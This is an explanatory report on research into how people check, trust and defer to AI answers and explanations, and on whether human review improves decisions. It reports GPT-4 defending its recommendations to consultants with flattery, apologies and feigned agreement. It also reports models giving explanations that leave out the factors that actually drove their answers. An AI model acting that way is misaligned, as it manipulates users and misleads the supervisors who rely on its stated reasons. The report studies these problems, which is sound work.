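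People can also catch an error without leaving the page if the reply contradicts itself. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions might account for part of the gap.

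### Lower trust without more editing

If users rarely read a simple list of sources, more precise links might help. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI-generated answer and its source research papers into individual claims. It then matches the claims so that users can see which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they do not support, and what the answer left out.

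Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA, the US space agency, tried it. They edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler tool that linked sentences in the AI's answers to passages in the papers. In both cases they could put questions to the AI while they worked. The researchers measured how much of the draft each person kept:

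share kept = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ number of words in the longer version)

If someone replaced 25 words of a 100-word draft, the share kept would be 0.75. The calculation ignores very common words such as "the".

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the simpler tool (an average of 3.68 compared with 4.22, on a scale from 1 to 7). But they kept about as much of the text (0.75 compared with 0.73) and were about as confident in the result. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

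Participants' comments suggest why their doubts did not lead to more editing. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One person wrote that the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. Others felt little need to correct a draft about papers they had not read. An analyst with an hour left before a board meeting may be in a similar position but has more to lose from a mistake.

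The experiment was small, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed it, for reasons such as rushing through or typing gibberish. It could easily have missed a moderate change in editing. The measure also only counts edits, so someone who checked every claim, found them all correct and changed nothing would get the same score as someone who checked nothing.

### Following answers known to be wrong

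A stricter test is to give people wrong answers on purpose, as Shaw and Nave (2026) did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement.

Participants answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short, confident explanation.

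The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no access to the chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in this experiment and in the third. The chatbot columns include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but did not use it.

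| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot gave the right answer | Chatbot gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that it misled people. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

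People might reasonably rely on such a system. At the rates in the first row, access to the chatbot raises overall accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The danger is that people followed individual wrong answers almost as readily as right ones.

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. Half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. People under time pressure consulted the chatbot slightly less, on 49.9% of puzzles instead of 53.9%, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. They followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% compared with 74.6%. Time pressure therefore made people worse at the puzzles but not noticeably more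 deferential to the chatbot. Under pressure, regular users of the chatbot solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

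Payment and feedback did not remove the problem. These participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot, but only 45.5% of those on which it was wrong. Overall, they did no better with a chatbot that was right half the time than without one. By the same calculation, it would have had to be right about 53% of the time to help them. A system has to be more accurate to help people who are trying hard and can solve the problem themselves.

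The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. At work, feedback may be harder to provide than money. Participants found out within seconds that they had been wrong, whereas a manager who puts an incorrect revenue figure in a report may find out months later or not at all. The puzzles also contained all the information needed to solve them, but a user who asks for last quarter's revenue cannot work it out without opening the data.

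### What real conversations show

In experiments, researchers choose the tasks and participants have little to lose. Biswas and Lin instead studied what people did in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, most of them with ChatGPT. The main analysis covered the 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot had written something checkable and the user's next message engaged with it.

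A language model sorted the users' next messages into three groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. "Accepting" meant continuing without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the replies.

The replies gave users little to inspect. While 31.9% invoked an authority, only 1.33% contained a written web address. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, because a small manual check found that about a third of the phrases the software had flagged were false alarms. Correcting for this would lower the figure to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share of replies with a web address.

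Users were more likely to check or challenge a reply, relative to accepting it, when it contained a web address. After adjustment for the topic, the platform and other factors, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.7 times as high as for other replies, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.9 times as high. This may not contradict the experiments, in which links made people more trusting, because the chatbots may have given links mainly for contentious questions or to users who had already asked for proof. The records therefore do not show that links cause scrutiny.

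Conversations also varied widely around the 28.7% average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 71% of replies. Conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group more often (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). This may be because technical advice is easier to test, since users can tell something is wrong when a program does not run.

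These records cannot show whether a user clicked a link, searched the web or asked a colleague, so the analysis counts someone who verified an answer privately and then moved on as accepting it. It counts a user who asks "Are you sure?" as checking, although the only reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake. It also leaves out every reply that the user did not respond to, including the last one in many conversations, which may be the answer the person copied into their work.

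The people in the two collections had either agreed to share their conversations or published them, and they may not resemble office workers. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the software's "checking" labels and 92% of a sample of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the software had missed.

### How often do people check?

The different studies define checking in very different ways:

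| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | People who relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy | 66% |
| CPA Practice Advisor | Workers who reviewed output rarely or only occasionally | 35% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations for which the user moved the mouse over one | 9.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Replies with sources for which the user opened one | 26% |
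| Biswas and Lin | Qualifying replies that the user questioned or disputed | 28.7% |

In the last three rows, users did not visibly check most answers. In the studies of clicks and conversations, a minority of people or conversations accounted for much of the checking. Whether anyone checks a particular business answer may therefore depend heavily on who asked for it.

None of these percentages shows what share of wrong answers users catch. A low rate of checking does little harm if people check the answers that are doubtful or where a mistake would have serious consequences. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave are more informative because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Participants missed most of the wrong answers.

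Click records also need careful interpretation, because they don't show whether someone opened a link to read further or to look for a mistake. Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more on its results but spent less time on them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Time spent on the page helps only a little, since a person can look at a contract for five minutes without finding the relevant clause.

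The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether trust drives reliance. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. The NASA participants who trusted the AI more also kept more of its text when they used the simpler tool. Yet PaperTrail lowered trust without any measurable change in editing. Both results can be true because trusting people may differ from sceptical ones in other ways, such as how much they enjoy working things out, and these differences remain when a new interface makes everyone slightly more doubtful. Doubtful users also need the time and knowledge to act on their doubt.

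Experiments with citations suggest that traceable answers will earn users' trust, as many developers expect, but that untraceable answers with convincing links will earn it too. Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because good sources helped people reject wrong answers even though most participants never opened one. To find out whether sources help its own staff in this way, a company could record in its traces which sources a user opened before accepting an answer, then compare those records with the answers that later turned out to be wrong.

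## Can the system's explanation replace the user's judgement?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A busy manager may still find the system's reasons sensible and accept the answer without checking anything else.

Suppose a system recommends that the company leave its contract with Harlow Freight. Its stated reasons are that Harlow has missed its delivery targets, that a rival charges 8% less, and that ending the contract early would cost only 5% of the annual fees. The explanation reads well, but the exit fee is 15%. The model may also have recommended leaving mainly because the manager's question sounded critical of Harlow, which it left out of its explanation. And the company may have unwritten plans for a warehouse that only Harlow can serve.

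The argument against letting the explanation decide generalises from cases like this one:

1. The reasons a system gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.
2. A wrong answer can come with reasons as convincing as those for a right one.
3. A recommendation depends on aims and facts that the system may not have.
4. Therefore, a user who finds the explanation convincing has not yet found out whether the answer is right.

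This conclusion still allows a user to rely on a system without checking. If a system has answered 98 of the last 100 similar questions correctly, accepting the next answer may be sensible, but the reason is the system's record, and the user could skip the explanation. Explanations can still be useful as lists of things to verify, as when a manager reads "5% of the annual fees" and opens the amendment to check.

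### Do the stated reasons match what changed the answer?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the model's computation, plausibility is how sensible it seems to readers, and utility is how much it helps them with their task. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and readers can't detect this from the text.

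As with citations, researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input and watching the answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this at the bank BNY. They gave models 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts such as age, financial goals and assets. The models chose the best of 13 financial advisors for each client and named the three facts that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then calculated two scores for each fact, with three runs for each score:

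necessity = share of runs in which changing the fact changed the choice of advisor

sufficiency = share of runs in which the choice stayed the same when the model saw only that fact about the client

For example, suppose a model's explanation for choosing an advisor is the client's age. If the model chooses the same advisor after the researchers change the age from 35 to 80, age has a low necessity score for that choice.

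In another task, the models rated the risk of a user's request to an AI system from 1 to 5 and named the three kinds of risk that had affected the rating most. The correlations in the table show how well the order of the named risks matched their measured influence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
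| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers in which an unnamed factor had higher necessity than a named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Answers in which an unnamed factor had higher sufficiency than a named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Across all the clients, the facts that the models most often gave as reasons were also the ones that most affected their choices. But for any single client, the model's list of reasons was more likely than not to leave out a fact that mattered more than some fact on the list.

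These percentages probably make the lists look somewhat worse than they were. In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues compared the weakest of three named facts with the strongest of fifteen unnamed ones. Each score came from only three runs, so one of the fifteen could have scored higher than the named fact by chance. Each request in the other task contained only three or four risks, which left few unnamed factors to compare and may partly explain the lower rates there.

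The models were recent and included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which the researchers ran at four levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out a fact with higher sufficiency in 76% of its advisor choices, compared with 40% at the highest level. More reasoning did not steadily improve how it ranked the facts it named.

An answer can be right even if its explanation or citation is unfaithful. For a single answer, it matters less whether the explanation is faithful than whether the stated reasons are true and enough to support the conclusion.

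Faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons match what drove the output, matters when someone uses those reasons to predict or correct the system. In the risk task, the models' explanations most often cited attempts to get around an AI system's safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. A supervisor who relied on the stated reasons would have adjusted the wrong part of the system.

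An explanation's faithfulness also matters when the user needs to know that a certain factor played no part. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on repayment. Reading the explanation would have helped them only if it was faithful, because an unfaithful one could have left out race and falsely reassured them.

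### When is a convincing explanation evidence?

The argument needs more than the bare possibility that a wrong answer has a convincing explanation. It needs this to happen nearly as often as with right answers. A standard rule of probability shows why:

odds of being right after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

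Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones come with convincing explanations. An answer with a convincing explanation then has an 81% chance of being right, so the user learns almost nothing from the explanation. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with convincing explanations, the chance would be 93%, and reading the explanation would be well worth the time.

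Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people in practice. Their 320 participants read short tables of facts about people and predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

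No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style didn't clearly raise reliance, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language, but it did make them slower. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

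*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. In it, 27 students chose the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered once on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a picture highlighting the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

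In a larger version with 100 students, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. These figures are weak evidence because the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and the two groups saw predictions from different AI models. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the paper was first called "The Persuasion Paradox" and that the researchers gave it a more cautious title and conclusion in August.

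DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which physicians and lay people judged images with AI help. The results suggest that the AI's explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation mostly makes people agree, an obvious remedy is to ask the system for reasons on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

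Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. A second saw the model's reasoning text, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. A third saw a summary of that text. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
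|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full reasoning text made as many correct judgements as those who saw the arguments, and the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was about 21 points in both groups. The summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

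The two-sided explanations did best only at getting people to reject wrong answers. That makes them attractive where a wrong figure does much more harm than a needless check. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

The results also depended on how well people knew the problem. When they thought they could solve it with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the solution, they did better with the answer alone, judging 80.0% correctly compared with 61.5% with two-sided arguments. These groups were small, but a well-written argument against a right answer could plausibly make people doubt what they know.

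People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. When people found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing explanation may therefore be a useful warning.

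Another proposal is to give people the evidence on both sides without a recommendation they could defer to. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not significantly improve decisions, and that people engaged little with the evidence. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a similar method improved decisions without taking longer. Two-sided explanations are worth trying, but so far there is no good reason to treat them as a substitute for checking.

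### A case where explanations helped a great deal

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which explanations clearly worked. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each question had a short argument and four possible answers. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four.

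| What students saw | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student who followed every prediction would have scored 60%. Students who saw only the predictions scored lower, because they overrode them too often or in the wrong places. Students who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the model alone. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only the predictions. In most of the other experiments, explanations either led people to follow more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones, or changed neither.

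With only 20 students per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a 24-point difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance. The result is a counterexample to any general claim that explanations only persuade. But the explanations did not replace the students' judgement. The students beat the model because they disagreed with it on some questions, and if they had let the explanations decide, they would presumably have repeated its four mistakes. Even with the best explanations, they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

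### Could the reader check the reasons?

The most likely explanation for the difference is how easily people could compare the reasons with something in front of them.

| Task | What it took to check the reasons | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes and student results (Marusich and colleagues) | Facts that participants did not have | No significant change |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Matching a description in words to a grid of shapes | No significant change |
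| Engineering entrance exam (Palod and colleagues) | Expertise that most participants lacked | From 53.8% to between 56.2% and 60.4% |
| Law-school admission test (Cohen and colleagues) | Comparing each reason with a short argument | From 48.5% to 72.5% |

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can look back and see whether an explanation adds a claim that the argument doesn't make. A table of facts about a student, however, doesn't settle whether the student passed. Good study habits and no earlier failures make a pass more likely, so an explanation that cites them to predict a pass is accurate and reasonable even when the student failed, and reading it more carefully would not expose the error.

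The visual puzzles show that making information available isn't enough. They also contained everything needed to solve them, but the reader had to turn sentences about shapes and positions back into pictures, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task.

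The experiments also differed in other ways, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate the causes. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles, and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the law-school questions. For the puzzles, the model had to explain its best answer. For the law-school questions, it had to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, and the students saw the text unedited. When the model chose the wrong option, its comments on the right one may have revealed the mistake. Commenting on every option resembles a two-sided explanation and may have contributed as much as the nature of the task.

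An older experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), fits the same pattern. People judged the fat content of food with an AI system's help. They were right 74% of the time when the system gave reasons and 68% when it gave only recommendations. Most people know something about which foods are fatty, so the participants had some way to check the reasons. Only 19 people saw recommendations without reasons, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

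Business answers include all of these cases. The notice period in a contract resembles a law-school question, because the manager can immediately check the answer against the clause if the explanation quotes it. A revenue figure does too, if the explanation shows which orders the query excluded and the user can see the totals. A forecast of next quarter's sales is more like predicting whether a student will pass, because it may be wrong even if every reason offered for it is true.

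A company can make more of the system's explanations checkable by asking for specific facts. "Harlow has performed poorly, so the company should leave" is too vague for the manager to test. If the system instead writes "Harlow missed its target in three of four quarters, and the amendment sets the exit fee at 5%", the manager can compare both claims with the delivery records and the amendment, and find that one is false.

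### Aims and facts the system may not have

Checking an answer against company records cannot show whether cheaper haulage is worth the disruption of changing supplier. That depends on what the company wants, which is the subject of the argument's third premise. The closest experimental evidence comes from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social benefits.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reports an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 real proposals for improving health care around the world. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal met the minimum standard to advance. They made some decisions alone, some with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each person worked under two of these three conditions, chosen at random.

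Some of the screening criteria were factual and others called for personal judgement. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. On matters of judgement, where there was no fact to check the rationale against, people followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

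People who clicked more while considering a rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen a rationale. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, since a sceptical reader can look up a factual claim.

Two versions of the same paper describe the effect of AI explanations on decision quality differently. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) states that AI recommendations improved people's decisions with or without rationales, and that the rationales added no further benefit. A later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), states that recommendations without explanations improved decisions but recommendations with them did not. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* summarises this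 as the explanation removing the improvement.

In both versions, rationales made people more compliant without improving their decisions. The versions differ on whether an explained recommendation was still better than no AI. The later version presumably reflects the researchers' current view, but "did not improve" may mean only that the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. If bare recommendations raised accuracy by five points and explained ones by three, only the first result might be statistically significant, although the two would hardly differ. It is safer to conclude that the rationales did not help than that they cancelled the AI's benefit.

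The later version is clearer about which mistakes rationales caused. Rationales made people especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing. Okoone adds that they also let through fewer weak ones. This trade-off could suit a company that screens payments for fraud, where a needless investigation costs little, but not one looking for new products. The AI's rationale is not enough to determine which mistake is worse for the company.

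The experiment also counts against a strong version of the premise. GPT-4 had no special knowledge of what MIT Solve valued, yet its recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to the experts', even though some of the criteria were matters of taste. A system can evidently make useful recommendations without sharing all of a company's aims. However, the experts' decisions are only a stand-in for quality, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

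A company can also give the system some of the missing aims and facts. It could provide a written list of priorities, just as a semantic layer provides the definition of revenue. The manager could add that the new warehouse depends on Harlow and ask again. But the manager first has to notice that the warehouse matters, and is more likely to notice by thinking about what the recommendation would change than by rereading the reasons for it.

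### What happens when users push back?

A user who doubts an explanation can ask the system to defend it. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

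When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 repeated it with more statistics and supporting information. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and the consultants' feelings. One technique was to agree with the user ("You are correct in your assessment") and then argue for the original recommendation.

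Walsh, writing for the business school where one of the researchers teaches, puts the study's size at 72 consultants, while other accounts give 244. The 72 are the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so the larger number may refer to a wider group from which they came. The right figure for the findings about pushing back is 72.

The study shows what GPT-4 wrote, but how much harm this did is less clear. A system should defend a right answer when a user challenges it, and giving way to every objection would be no better than persisting. Persistence is a problem only if the system defends wrong answers as firmly as right ones.

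GPT-4 is also several generations old, and neither this study nor the MIT Solve experiment shows how late-2026 models behave. The evidence on newer models is indirect. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to more recent models and found the explanations similar enough that they did not expect substantially different results, but they did not test the new explanations on people. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students with law-school questions, and GPT-5.4 named its influences more accurately when it reasoned longer. None of this shows whether a newer model simply changes its answer, keeps it or reconsiders it properly when a user objects.

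Walsh recommends that employees check facts outside the chat, and that companies use separate AI systems to criticise the output. These reviewers may have a similar weakness if they read the explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had a program forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and language models explain the forecasts in writing. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then made 2,730 judgements as stand-ins for ordinary readers. In one task, they estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time when they saw the data, a technical breakdown of the forecast and the program's past accuracy, and 39.2% when they also saw a written explanation.

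The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. They appeared to make the models worse at flagging forecasts based on abnormal data, and Lukassen and colleagues found signs that extra text raised the models' stated confidence regardless of its content. The experiment had no human participants, so it provides little evidence of how managers would react. The results are more relevant to companies that use AI reviewers, and suggest letting the reviewer judge the answer and the data before it sees the explanation.

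A company can test how its own system responds to challenges by taking 50 answers known to be right and 50 known to be wrong, and objecting to each in the same words. If the system stands by 45 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones, its persistence doesn't help the user distinguish between them. If it stands by 45 of the right answers but only 10 of the wrong ones, asking it to reconsider is a useful check, although a user who relied on that check alone would still accept those 10 wrong answers.

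## Does human review make the final decision better?

Many companies require a person to approve an AI system's answer before it takes effect. Keeping a human in the loop this way can serve three purposes. The reviewer may catch errors, may supply facts and priorities that the system lacks, and can answer for the decision if it goes wrong. In the Harlow Freight case, a contracts manager might notice that the exit fee is 15%, not 5%, remember that only Harlow can serve the planned warehouse, and take responsibility for the decision.

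*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to guarantee any of this, since it can mean any kind of human input at any level. Only the first purpose concerns accuracy, and researchers have tested it by comparing people alone, AI alone and both together.

### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They expressed each difference in performance as a number, g:

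g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average human-AI combination at about the 41st percentile of scores for whichever did better alone.

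People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team tested people on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

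The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (g = +0.53). Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between studies, so a company can't use either average to predict its own results. It also may not know in advance whether its staff or its system is better.

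### Recent trials with professionals

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging trials. In it, 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded, checking files of about 55 pages against seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, while others had an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the lines it relied on.

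The assisted students were more accurate and about a quarter faster. They also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

Trials in medicine have been less favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. Everett and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a system designed for collaboration, which compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on any disagreements. It helped 70 clinicians, but they did no better than the AI alone.

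| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt cases, average of seven requirements (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Difficult medical cases, 2024 (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a collaborative system (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

A third medical study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), had 101 physicians write treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians who used the AI wrote better plans but still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good advice the AI had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's own.

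Something similar may happen in business. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as evaluating suppliers' contracts. Access to one of 13 AI models raised their average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. More powerful models produced better work on their own, but the people using them did no better than those using weaker ones. Merali thinks people stop once the work is good enough. However, a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay, so many still had a reason to improve their work. They may instead have been unable to tell which output was better.

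### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft, suggests an explanation for these results. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator then needs more skill than average. But the operator no longer practises, so their skills fade.

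People also struggle to keep watching a machine. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check the decisions of a machine that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people do.

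An analyst who has written revenue queries for years knows to exclude cancelled orders. If she then spends two years approving AI-written queries, she may become slower to notice when that condition is missing. Her successor, who has never written one, may not know to look for it. Bainbridge had the same worry about factories, where the first people to supervise the machines relied on skills they had learned by doing the work themselves. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or train on simulators. She also thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they see so few failures.

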